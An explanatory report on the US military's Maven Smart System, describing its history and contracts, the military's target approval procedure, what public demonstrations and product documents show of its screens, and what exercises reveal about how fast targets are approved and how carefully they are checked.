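# The Maven Smart System: how the US military reviews machine detections and approves targets on screen

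## What the Maven Smart System is and how a target is normally approved

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the US military's main software for viewing sensor data on one map, reviewing objects that computer vision has picked out, and passing some of them on towards an attack. Palantir Technologies, an American data-analytics company, builds most of it. MSS shows drone video, satellite images, radar returns and the positions of friendly units on the same screen, where users can also manage possible targets. It is a decision-support system, which means that the software informs or recommends and a person formally decides. Critics doubt that the person always does much deciding, and say that approval has been reduced to clicking a button.

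The Pentagon's descriptions of MSS vary. In spring 2026, the website of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) listed MSS as a tactical platform for fusing sensor data and detecting objects in real time. A Marine Corps message of October 2026, which Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, describes a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform that supports "all Joint functions", which include supply and planning as well as intelligence and firepower. The Marine Corps description is closer to how MSS is used now. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September 2026 that MSS also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. Many people with MSS accounts therefore do not work on targets.

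### The programme and the platform

People often use "Maven" to mean two things. Project Maven is the Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that produced the computer-vision models, among other things. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the platform on which users see what those models find. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the two and describes the programme's automatic target recognition as one of many data feeds into MSS. The difference matters when something goes wrong. If a model labels a bus as a missile launcher, the fault lies in the computer vision. If the screen shows the label without the age of the image, the fault lies in the platform. If an officer approves an attack on the bus, that is a separate, human failure.

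Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded the project on 26 April 2017 with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work told the new team to automate part of the viewing for the campaign against the Islamic State, starting with algorithms that detect and classify objects and alert an analyst. The team was to fit the algorithms into existing systems in 90-day rounds. Work wrote about intelligence and the burden on analysts, and gave the algorithms no part in approving attacks. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, said in a 2017 Department of Defense news story that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects.

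Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI, and Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards, according to CSIS. Palantir kept the rights to its core platform, while the government owns what it has configured on top. This helps explain how officials can call MSS both government-owned and a Palantir product.

Responsibility for the project has moved several times within the Pentagon. The under secretary for intelligence oversaw it at first. Around 2022, the Biden administration divided it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, and the CDAO. Congress delayed the transfer for a time, as an official complained in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022). According to CSIS, NGA produced the computer-vision models and did the other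 imagery work, while the CDAO paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that deal with text.

MSS left the prototype stage in May 2024. The Army then awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend the system to thousands of users on the Joint Staff and at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million, to about $1.3 billion through 2029. NGA added a separate $28 million contract for its analysts (MeriTalk, *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*).

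Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's large language model, onto classified networks, and Claude later powered the language functions of MSS. In 2026, Anthropic refused contract terms that would have dropped its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. When CSIS wrote, it was still unclear whose models would replace Claude in MSS.

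### The March 2026 memo and what followed

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. An analyst quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) called this as permanent a position as a programme can get. (CJADC2, or Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.) NGA's share of Maven had been a programme of record since 2023. Feinberg also moved the administration and oversight of MSS from NGA to the CDAO, and shifted the contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline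 for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported that he promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability.

The public record since then contains little on accountability. The Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to widen access to MSS, and in the summer it appointed an Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, as programme director, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). In September an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. By late November an anonymous source said that Solsbury no longer held the post, and Pentagon spokespersons would not say who did. The office's website now names only its two top officials, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after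 Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Vincent mentions Feinberg's order but does not say whether the Pentagon met his September deadline.

The number of users has grown faster than the institutions around them. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the director of NGA, said there were 20,000 active users, according to the agency's transcript, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). He was counting people who reached "NGA Maven" through more than 35 tools, although later accounts attach the number to MSS. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said there were about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These figures roughly fit Palantir's claim that its user base doubles every six months. But they all come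 from the Pentagon or Palantir, and none distinguishes clerks who open supply charts from officers who approve attacks.

By March 2026 every combatant command used MSS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of its listed commands from 1 October, and the Coast Guard now plans to adopt the system too, as Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former naval officer who has studied the system, told DefenseScoop that formal training had lagged because MSS was not a programme of record, and she said the military services take on training and maintenance only once a system has that status. She also thought MSS would have spread more slowly if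 it had been a programme of record from the start.

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. NCIA, the NATO agency that handled the purchase, called it one of the quickest in the alliance's history in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the NATO version reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared to run on NATO's classified network. It works with language models from France's Mistral and from Meta.

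### From a detection to a strike

The US military uses MSS to carry out a target approval procedure that long predates the software. The main manual is Joint Publication 3-60, on joint targeting. The details differ between commands and services, and the steps often overlap, but the general sequence is as follows.

| Step | What people have to settle | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Is there an object here of a kind that matters? | Imagery analysts, with sensors and computer-vision models |
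| Nominate | Should the staff consider it as a target? | Analysts and targeting staff |
| Vet | Is the intelligence about it accurate? | Intelligence analysts, for planned targets often from several agencies |
| Validate | Would an attack fit the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law? | Targeting and operations staff, with a military lawyer advising |
| Approve | May the force attack it? | A commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the authority |
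| Assign a weapon | Which aircraft, gun or missile should attack, and when? | Operations staff and weapons specialists |
| Strike | Is the situation still what the approval assumed? | The crew, and whoever controls the attack |
| Assess | What did the weapon hit, and does the target need another attack? | Intelligence analysts and operations staff |

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a road beside an orchard, and a computer-vision model draws a box round a lorry and labels it a rocket launcher. An object that the model has located and labelled is called a detection. Whitworth said that NGA receives millions of detections each day, so hardly any of them can become targets. An analyst watches the video, agrees that the lorry carries launch tubes, and nominates it. The nomination adds the launcher to a list of candidate targets but does not authorise any action against it.

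Vetting checks the facts. A second analyst asks when the drone took the picture, whether the coordinates are right and whether radar has traced a recent rocket back to this orchard. The lorry might be a decoy, a wreck or a friendly vehicle. Once the facts are established, validation determines whether the force may attack. Staff check whether the commander has made rocket launchers a priority and whether this one is covered by the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and against whom the force may fire. The lawyer advises on whether the launcher is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain. If a clinic stands 150 metres away, the staff have to estimate how far blast and fragments will reach, and they may propose a smaller warhead. That estimate depends on the weapon, so staff usually suggest one before the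 approval, although the table might imply that they do so afterwards.

CSIS's use of the word "validation" can mislead, because it refers to users confirming or correcting the labels that AI has put on objects. In targeting terminology, that is a small part of vetting, and a user who confirms that the lorry is a rocket launcher has not considered whether anyone may attack it.

A person with the required authority must approve the target. How senior that person must be depends on the rules of engagement, the kind of target and the civilian harm the staff expect. The approver is responsible for, among other things, positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object is the lawful target it appears to be. Whitworth described this as the prerogative of the president, the secretary of defense and the engagement authorities to whom they delegate. His agency set standards for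 the models but did not claim the authority to make this decision.

The commander approves the strike in the orchard on condition that two farm workers leave first. A missile battery receives the coordinates, and its crew fires after someone watching the drone feed sees the workers leave. Analysts then check the video for a burnt chassis and for any harm to people nearby. They may find that the strike was a mistake and the lorry was carrying irrigation pipes, but by then it is too late to help the driver.

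Each check guards against a different error. An attack on a correctly detected launcher can still be refused, for example because the launcher is parked in a hospital courtyard. Approval can also follow the proper procedure but rest on a false detection, if everyone after the first analyst accepts the label without checking it. A report of someone "clicking on a target" is therefore ambiguous without more detail, since the click may have confirmed a label, nominated a candidate or approved an attack.

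### Planned targets, sudden targets and protected places

How thoroughly people can do all this depends on how much time they have. In deliberate targeting, the military attacks targets it has planned in advance. If the launcher sits in a known garage inside a barracks, analysts can spend weeks building a file on it, and several agencies can examine the file. The commander can then approve the target as one entry in a list used to draw up the daily plan for air operations. Planners typically start on each day's plan about three days ahead.

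Dynamic targeting covers targets that the force finds too late for that planning, or that change after it. A launcher that fires from the orchard and drives off may leave the force ten minutes to act. Doctrine has a shorter sequence for these cases (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and vetting, validation and approval all happen within the "target" step. The intelligence officer, the lawyer and the person with authority may sit in one room and work through their questions almost at once. Their legal duties are the same, but they have less chance to seek out information they haven't already been given.

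Slow targeting can also be dangerous because information goes out of date. A drone's camera shows where a moving launcher is now, but a building that analysts vetted a year ago may since have become a school. MSS supports both kinds of targeting. The Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed lists deliberate planning and target management among the platform's basic capabilities.

A no-strike list names places that the force must not attack because the law of war or American policy protects them, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and refugee camps. The command responsible for an operation keeps the list, using entries from intelligence agencies, other government departments and sometimes aid organisations that report their own locations. Removing an entry requires a formal decision, for instance when there is evidence that enemy troops are firing from a school. A separate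 restricted list holds lawful targets that are subject to special limits, such as a bridge the commander wants to keep intact.

In the orchard case, the clinic would be on the no-strike list if someone had entered it at the right coordinates and kept the entry current. Leaving a building off the list does not change its legal status. An ordinary house, for example, is not on any list but is still a civilian object, and the staff need positive grounds before they may treat it as anything else.

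### What outsiders can examine

The public knows much more about this procedure than about how MSS implements it. Palantir and the Pentagon have demonstrated the software, and CSIS has read some unpublished product documents. Soldiers have written about using it, often in the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises. There are a few figures for the accuracy of the detections. Officials and reporters have described its use in war, most recently against Iran, and investigators have documented strikes that killed civilians. Psychologists have tested how people treat a machine's advice, accident inquiries have examined air-defence crews who acted on it, and lawyers have argued over what a human decision requires. These sources provide evidence about different things. A demonstration can show that an approval button exists, but not how long a tired officer looks at the image before pressing it. An investigator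 may prove that a missile hit the wrong building but be unable to learn which software had listed the building, or what the person who approved the target saw.

The working system, its logs and its data are classified, so nobody outside the government and its contractors can inspect them. Even basic questions often go unanswered. In spring 2026 DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether they had received Feinberg's memo and whether the transition might disrupt their use of MSS. Four confirmed receiving the memo, and most of the others referred the question to the Pentagon or declined to comment. The Pentagon declined to answer, citing operational security, and Palantir referred questions to the Pentagon. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's public demonstration that March was an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out much of what MSS does.

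## What public demonstrations and product documents show of the screens and steps

The demonstration that the former official called a commercial is still the fullest public view of MSS. Cameron Stanley gave it on 12 March 2026 at AIPCon 9, a conference for Palantir's customers, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Palantir released the video the next day. Stanley talks for a little over ten minutes, about two of them on the software. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a set of third-party notes on the video, includes a transcript and describes the main screens.

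The event was promotional, and hospitals and a rodeo organiser presented their own Palantir projects on the same stage. heise's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain* found no independently verifiable evidence for the success figures speakers quoted. Stanley's screens are still good evidence of what a user can click on. A 2023 Palantir brochure, CSIS's reading of unpublished documents and a later demonstration for journalists in London supply some of the missing details.

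### The map and its symbols

The main screen is a map. Stanley stressed that users can switch different types of data on and off and act on what they see without changing programs. His screens included satellite imagery and a flight-tracking feed, according to Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article. One image showed Woody Island, which China holds in the South China Sea, overlaid with threat zones and range rings. In 2024, the MSS at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The think tank CSIS takes that number from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since.

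When a computer-vision model recognises a possible target in drone or satellite video, MSS draws a yellow box round it. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike areas, according to February 2024 Bloomberg reporting summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The colours seem to vary, since Flecto describes red boxes round the vehicles in Stanley's drone video.

A yellow box means only that an object resembles something the model was trained to detect. Blue boxes are based on the no-strike list, so a clinic missing from that list would not get one.

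Breaking Defense (2025) reported that users of MSS, which NATO had just bought, can customise their screens and add tools from other companies while working from the same underlying data. Two users may therefore see that data differently. If an officer can hide the layer that holds the no-strike areas, she could approve a target beside a hospital that is outlined in blue only on her colleague's screen. Palantir may well prevent this, but neither Stanley's demonstration nor the brochure shows whether it does.

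### Left click, right click, left click

Stanley explained why the Pentagon wanted more than a map with detections marked on it. Project Maven had begun on the assumption that giving soldiers good computer vision would be enough. He showed a photograph of an operations centre during a Scarlet Dragon exercise, full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. Staff were moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and he concluded that the real problem was the workflow. He now asks nine questions before applying AI to a decision, including which part of the process it will speed up and how far it will reduce human input. None of them is about how a user would notice that the machine was wrong, unless "How are you measuring success?" covers it.

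In the demonstration, models have already drawn boxes around the vehicles in a drone video, and Stanley narrows the possible targets to one car in a car park. He describes moving a detection into the targeting workflow as "left click, right click, left click". The screen shows a menu over the vehicle with the entry "Nominate to board". Most likely, the first click selects the car, the second opens the menu and the third chooses the entry.

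The three clicks therefore nominate a target but do not approve an attack. The machine has supplied a box, a label and a position, and the person has chosen this car over the others. Vetting, validation and approval come afterward.

According to the subtitle of Bivens's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a "few clicks" finalise the selection of a target, but in the remarks Bivens quotes, Stanley is only moving a detection into a workflow. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a critical essay that reconstructs the interface from public demonstrations and training material, places approval or execution after the clicks, which fits the menu. However, the essay describes the three clicks as creating a "formal detection", while the menu uses the term nomination. This is partly because Stanley uses the word "detection" for the object both before and after the clicks.

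### From the board to the damage report

After the last click, the car appears as a card on the target board. The board is laid out like a kanban board, a project management tool in which cards move from left to right through columns as work advances. Stanley's board had seven columns: deliberate, dynamic, pending pairing, paired, in execution, pending BDA and complete. Pairing means matching a target with a weapon, and BDA stands for battle damage assessment. Deliberate and dynamic are two kinds of targeting, so a card probably enters through one or the other, although Flecto presents the seven columns as one continuous path.

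No column is named for vetting, validation or approval, and the audience did not see anyone decide that the target was lawful to attack as it moved from nomination to pairing. Stanley said only that every column "produces a different type of decision-making process". The software may require an approval before a card can move on, or staff may make these decisions elsewhere and then move the card. Palantir may also have simplified the board for the presentation.

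A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes what should attack the car. It ranks the available weapons and vehicles on five criteria: AGM match, time to target, distance, fuel and munitions. (AGM is probably the attack guidance matrix, a commander's table of which kinds of target to attack, when and with what.) The user weights the criteria with sliders and can leave the tool running so that the ranking updates as the situation changes. In the demonstration, the top match was a Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, with a .50-calibre machine gun and a time to target of 4 minutes 23 seconds. According to the Arms Control Association, Stanley told the conference that MSS also generates courses of action, which cover the direction of attack as well as the munitions.

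"Top match" means the best option under the weights someone has chosen. Suppose a helicopter could reach the car in three minutes but was low on fuel. A user who gave weight only to time would see the helicopter at the top, while a user who gave fuel more weight might see the Stryker. Palantir does not appear to have published the formula or the default slider settings. Defense One (2026) lists matching munitions with targets as one of Maven's three core functions.

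None of the five criteria concerns people near the car. A machine gun endangers bystanders differently than a missile does, so the staff should revisit their estimate of civilian harm when the weapon changes. Flecto describes no screen where they do this, although the attack guidance or a later check might cover it.

Once the user has selected an option, Stanley said, "we can move directly into how do we action that target". CSIS concludes from the public demonstrations that the user can order the strike from the same interface and then watch its effects. Artificial Bureaucracy says that the system either sends the package to an officer for approval or moves it to execution, depending on who is using it. If that is right, a click that orders a strike when made by someone with the authority to approve targets only requests one when made by a junior officer. Stanley did not say which kind of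 user he was playing.

Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* concludes from conversations with Palantir staff in London in May 2026 that the platform behind MSS can link sensor to weapon automatically once a person has approved the target. In one example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only had to release the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in Britain, said that a human remains in the loop and that the military decides how much to automate, within the law. These are capabilities of Palantir's platform, which European forces also use, and Rozouvan does not report that American units have set up MSS this way.

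The last screen records the damage. It lists the target as physically destroyed and functionally destroyed, and reports no collateral damage, with ">95%" beside each entry. The figure is presumably a confidence level, though it is unclear whether an analyst or a model supplied it. Overhead video can clearly show a burning car but is much less useful for establishing who was behind a nearby wall, so reporting "no collateral damage" with that much confidence would need more evidence than the video provides.

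| On the screen | What the machine supplies | What the person does | Step in the targeting process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes on drone video | A position and label for each vehicle | Looks at the vehicles and picks one | Find |
| Left click, right click, left click | A menu with "Nominate to board" | Sends the car to the board | Nominate |
| Target board | A card and a set of columns | Moves the card along | Unclear; vetting, validation and approval have no column |
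| Recommender | A ranked list of weapons | Sets the weights and selects an option | Assign a weapon |
| Strike order | A link to the unit or weapon | Orders the attack, or asks someone else to | Strike, and possibly approve |
| Damage panel | Sensor feeds and a form | Judges the result, or accepts a judgement | Assess |

Stanley counted clicks only for the nomination, so the total for the whole sequence is unknown. Flecto reduces the human part to three yes-or-no decisions: nominating the target, accepting the top match and approving the course of action. This is Flecto's interpretation, and Stanley does not describe the job that way in the transcript.

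The two minutes on stage do not show how long a real case takes. Palantir seems to have assembled the sequence from separate examples, since a Stryker cannot drive to Woody Island. Stanley said only that the process had taken hours when the work started and that his team had since cut the time significantly.

### Approvals, roles and records in the Target Workbench

Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for the part of the software that holds the board, helps explain the missing approval column. Customers name the board's columns after their own procedure, choose which actions users can take and decide what triggers a warning. A combatant command's board may therefore look quite different from the one on Stanley's screen. Palantir wrote the brochure to sell software, and it may be out of date because the product changes fast.

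One Workbench setting lets the customer specify which approvals the software requires before anyone acts on "sensitive targets or in sensitive contexts". The customer decides what counts as sensitive, and Palantir specifies no minimum for everything else. One headquarters might require both a lawyer and a general to approve any target within 500 metres of a school, but only one officer to approve a launcher in open desert, while another headquarters might require fewer approvals. Palantir also advertises that users can "dynamically change the loop" when the facts diverge from the initial assumptions, which could mean adding or dropping a check.

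What users can see and do depends on their role and clearance. Palantir gives the example of an imagery analyst who sees only the columns relevant to that job, such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". The example confirms that a board can include an approval stage, and it contradicts Flecto's remark that the entire chain of command sees the same picture. Restricting the view protects secrets, and permissions can prevent unauthorized actions. However, an analyst who doubted a label might never see the card move on to pairing, and so might not know that the doubt had not been passed on.

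A tab called Activities lists the changes users make to a target, such as moving it to another column or editing the damage fields. After a bad strike, an investigator could use such a log to work out when the target changed columns and, if the log includes names, who moved it. Because opening a photograph does not change the target's card, a log like the one described in Palantir's brochure would show that an officer approved a target at 14:07, but not whether she had looked at the image first. The platform may record viewing elsewhere.

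Users can attach evidence to each card, including detections, photographs and documents from inside or outside the platform. They can also link the card to the live position of a moving object. An approver could open the card for the car and find the drone image, a radar track and an analyst's note in one place, instead of having to collect them from several systems. Palantir says that users can attach evidence, but not that a card needs evidence to move to the next stage.

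The Workbench also uses the high-payoff target list, the commander's list of the kinds of target whose loss would most help the operation, to determine what users can add to the board. The software can warn users about the "decay time" of intelligence, or how quickly a report goes stale, and it can connect to the no-strike list. In the orchard case, a good configuration would accept the rocket launcher because launchers are on the commander's list, show the clinic 150 metres away and flag a picture that was several hours old. Palantir presents the no-strike connection as a way to give users a complete picture of the target's surroundings. Another setting probably determines whether an overlap with a protected place blocks the card or only appears on the screen.

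### What the language models do

Stanley did not mention language models when he walked through the clicks. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, the models that find objects and combine sensor data are older and of a different kind, and no language model detects targets or pairs them with weapons. Language models only summarise documents and answer queries, according to the essay. They are available in MSS through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects them to a customer's data.

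CSIS found four such functions in Palantir's unpublished documents. Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who do not write code build and test functions that run on a language model. Machine-Assisted Disclosure helps with the slow process of sharing intelligence with allies by tracking the rules, processing requests and sending out what the rules allow. Much of this is office work that need not involve targets.

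Other uses come closer to a targeting decision. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. NDTV, citing Wired, describes a Palantir demonstration in which the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, and the analyst then asks a chatbot about it. CSIS describes a 2023 Palantir video in which the assistant also proposes courses of action, and the analyst advances parts of the plan from the same window. The video showed capabilities Palantir was still planning. In March 2026, the company published an example in which an AIP agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

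These examples show that Artificial Bureaucracy's division is a little too neat. Even if a language model never draws a box round a lorry, its output can link the lorry to a pattern of missile units leaving their barracks, which may change how the analyst judges the detection. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The public demonstrations do not show which steps would account for that.

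NGA has used AI to produce intelligence as well as to assist analysts. Jamison (2025) reported in *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* that by June 2025 the agency had adopted a standard disclosure for intelligence products made by AI. Whitworth explained that the template labeled the product "100 percent machine-generated" and stated that no human hands had taken part in producing or sending it. In the news report that Station HYPO reposted, he suggested that such products were already circulating at the highest levels of government. In September 2025 Politico reported a larger plan for Maven to use language models to send wholly machine-generated intelligence to combatant commanders by June 2026.

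NGA does not appear to have announced whether it met the June date or dropped the plan. Whitworth left the agency in November 2025, and Feinberg moved the administration of MSS to the CDAO three months before the June date. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, Bredenkamp (2026), the agency's new director, described a more conventional use of Maven to Congress. She testified that analysts use its computer vision to detect objects so that they can sort through imagery and pass on intelligence quickly. She also expected the volume of data that NGA takes in to more than triple by fiscal 2032, so the pressure to automate remains.

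Labelling these products helps only if the label stays with them. Suppose a model detects a launcher, a language model writes a report based on that detection, and someone attaches the report to the launcher's card. An officer who opens the card would see that the detection and the report agree, although both come from one model's reading of one image. A "machine-generated" label on the report would at least give the officer a reason to ask where it came from.

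### What the demonstrations leave out

Someone judging a detection needs to know the model's confidence in it. Artificial Bureaucracy reports that the machine-learning systems under MSS produce confidence intervals, but Flecto's notes mention no confidence score beside the boxed vehicles or on the target's card. The only percentages in the notes are from the damage panel, after the strike. MSS may well display scores to its real users. If it does, outsiders do not know whether a box appears at 60 per cent confidence or only at 90, or who sets the threshold.

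A model that classifies a vehicle generally calculates a score for every category it can assign, but the screen may show only the highest-scoring one. If a vehicle scores 48 per cent as a rocket launcher and 45 per cent as a lorry carrying pipes, "rocket launcher" is the correct output, but an analyst who saw both scores would look for another image. The demonstration did not show any runner-up categories. On Stanley's recommender screen, the target appeared only as "Computer Vision Detection", which describes how MSS found the object but not what it was.

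The public record is more informative about the age of data, because Palantir advertises warnings about it. The brochure does not specify which data's age is measured. A drone image may be ten seconds old while the database entry identifying the building in it is years old, and a warning tied to the image would not catch the old entry. Stanley's demonstration, as Flecto describes it, included no warning about old data.

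Evidence against a target is the least visible part of the process. Palantir promises that AI-generated insights will "surface key supporting intelligence", which may only mean relevant intelligence, and users can attach a document containing evidence against a target. But neither the brochure nor the notes on the demonstration describe a field for objections or a search for signs that the label is wrong. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The demonstrations support the claim about speed, at least on stage. To support the rest, Palantir would have to show a harder case, such as a user discovering that a convincing detection is false. In Stanley's example, the chosen vehicle went all the way to "destroyed", and none of the seven columns on his board was for rejected targets.

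## What exercises and soldiers' accounts show about workflow and speed

Soldiers who use MSS do reject detections, although nobody did so in Stanley's demonstration. Most public information about their routine comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, whose divisions deploy at short notice. The corps began testing MSS for targeting in 2020, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a Field Artillery Association article by Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, one of the corps's targeting officers, describes how its staff uses the software. The article is undated, but its contents place it in mid-2023. Chabrier-Montijo wrote to recommend the models, which he had worked on with NGA and Palantir, but he also describes checks that Stanley left out.

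### From a satellite image to a weapon

BAS-T, or Broad Area Surveillance-Targeting, is the part of Maven that searches satellite images of large areas. Its computer-vision models search optical and radar images for missile launchers, towed guns, radars, ships and other military equipment. The detections appear on a live layer of the MSS map that the whole staff can see, so an imagery analyst sees a new detection at the same moment as the field artillery intelligence officer, who connects the intelligence staff with the guns. This saves time, but because everyone sees the label "launcher" before anyone has checked it, a second opinion may be less independent than one from an analyst who starts with an unmarked image. Chabrier-Montijo does not raise this possible drawback.

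Analysts accept or reject the detections in an image, and their decisions help improve the models. Accepting a detection here only confirms its label.

The staff then vets and validates detections against three documents that the commander has approved beforehand. Chabrier-Montijo names them without explaining them, but they are standard in Army targeting. The high-payoff target list, the commander's ranking of targets by value, might put rocket launchers first and supply lorries ninth. The target selection standards set how accurate and how fresh a report must be before the staff may treat it as a target. They might require a position within 100 metres and a sighting in the last 30 minutes, and a report that falls short counts only as a suspected target until someone confirms it. The attack guidance matrix, which covers timing and weapons, might tell the staff to destroy launchers with rockets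 as soon as it finds them. (Chabrier-Montijo abbreviates the matrix to AGM, which supports reading "AGM match" on Stanley's recommender screen the same way.)

Stanley's three clicks cover very little of this. Chabrier-Montijo describes the staff vetting and validating a detection before sending it to the Target Workbench. If the corps always works in that order, that would explain why Stanley's board had no column for vetting or validation. But Chabrier-Montijo also mentions nominating targets in the Workbench, so some of the checking may happen there. Either way, the number of clicks is a poor measure of how much thought went into a target.

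The three documents also help explain how a careful staff could be quick. The commander has already made the general choice, so the staff only has to decide whether this lorry fits it. That works well for a launcher in open desert but less well in the orchard, because the documents deal mainly with the value of a target, the quality of the report and the choice of weapon. They don't cover the farm workers or the clinic unless the commander has written a restriction into the matrix. Those concerns are handled through the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the lawyer, and Chabrier-Montijo mentions none of the three. He was writing for other artillery specialists about a new tool, so the omission is weak evidence about what the corps does.

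From the Workbench, the staff can send a target to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the software Army artillery units use to plan and direct fire. They can also publish the target on a tactical data link as a track, a standard message that gives an object's position and identity and that aircraft and air operations centres can read. Presumably someone at the other end still has to order the attack. MSS can also exchange data with an older joint targeting system, but according to the Field Artillery Association article, the corps does not use that system because it cannot handle the increased flow of data.

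The corps has also rehearsed a much slower kind of approval. Sensitive Target Approval and Review is the process for attacks that the commander lacks the authority to approve because of their likely civilian harm or political consequences. The decision can go as high as the secretary of defense or the president. According to Chabrier-Montijo, an exercise in January 2023 showed that the corps could complete this review within two hours using BAS-T and the Workbench. He does not say how long the review usually takes, how many targets were involved or who played the senior officials. Two hours may be quick for a file that several headquarters have to read, but it is over a hundred times as long as the "target pass" of under a minute that the corps later advertised.

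Much of the time saved seems to come from moving files faster. DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023) reports how Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, described the corps's method to reporters in December 2022. An algorithm flags something that may be of interest, and analysts examine it and answer yes or no. The software then sends the case to the people who must validate it, some of them in other countries. Bang said that this step used to take days and sometimes weeks, and that the Army was automating it. If he was right, a staff could save days without reducing the time analysts spend examining an image. The system could also reduce that time, but a figure for the whole process would not show whether it had.

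### The first Scarlet Dragon exercises

Most of the public timings come from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the corps develops MSS with other services and the companies that write the software. The series started in 2020 as a table-top exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters (St Clair, 2025, *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*). Since then the corps has held a round every three or four months.

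In the first live fire, that December, an algorithm found a tank in commercial satellite images of Fort Bragg, and a Marine missile system destroyed it. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) quotes Bloomberg as calling this the first time American soldiers had hit a target that an AI program located and identified. The tank was inflatable and stood in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That was enough to test whether the corps could connect the images, the software and the launcher at all, but in a war an inflatable tank is a decoy, and a good analyst would have rejected the detection.

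Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, told a conference in August 2024 that the "digital target pass" in that first round took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. MeriTalk (2024) reported his claim that the corps could by then pass targets in under a minute.

This figure is hard to interpret because neither report states when the clock started or stopped. Army Times describes the first round as finding the tank, passing the data and striking, which suggests that the 743 minutes covered much of the process. But the word "pass" suggests only the transfer from one system to another. If the early figure ran from the satellite image to the launcher, and the later one from the moment an officer pressed "send", most of the improvement would come from timing a shorter stretch of work. The corps may well have used the same start and finish both times, but Cogbill is not reported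 to have said so.

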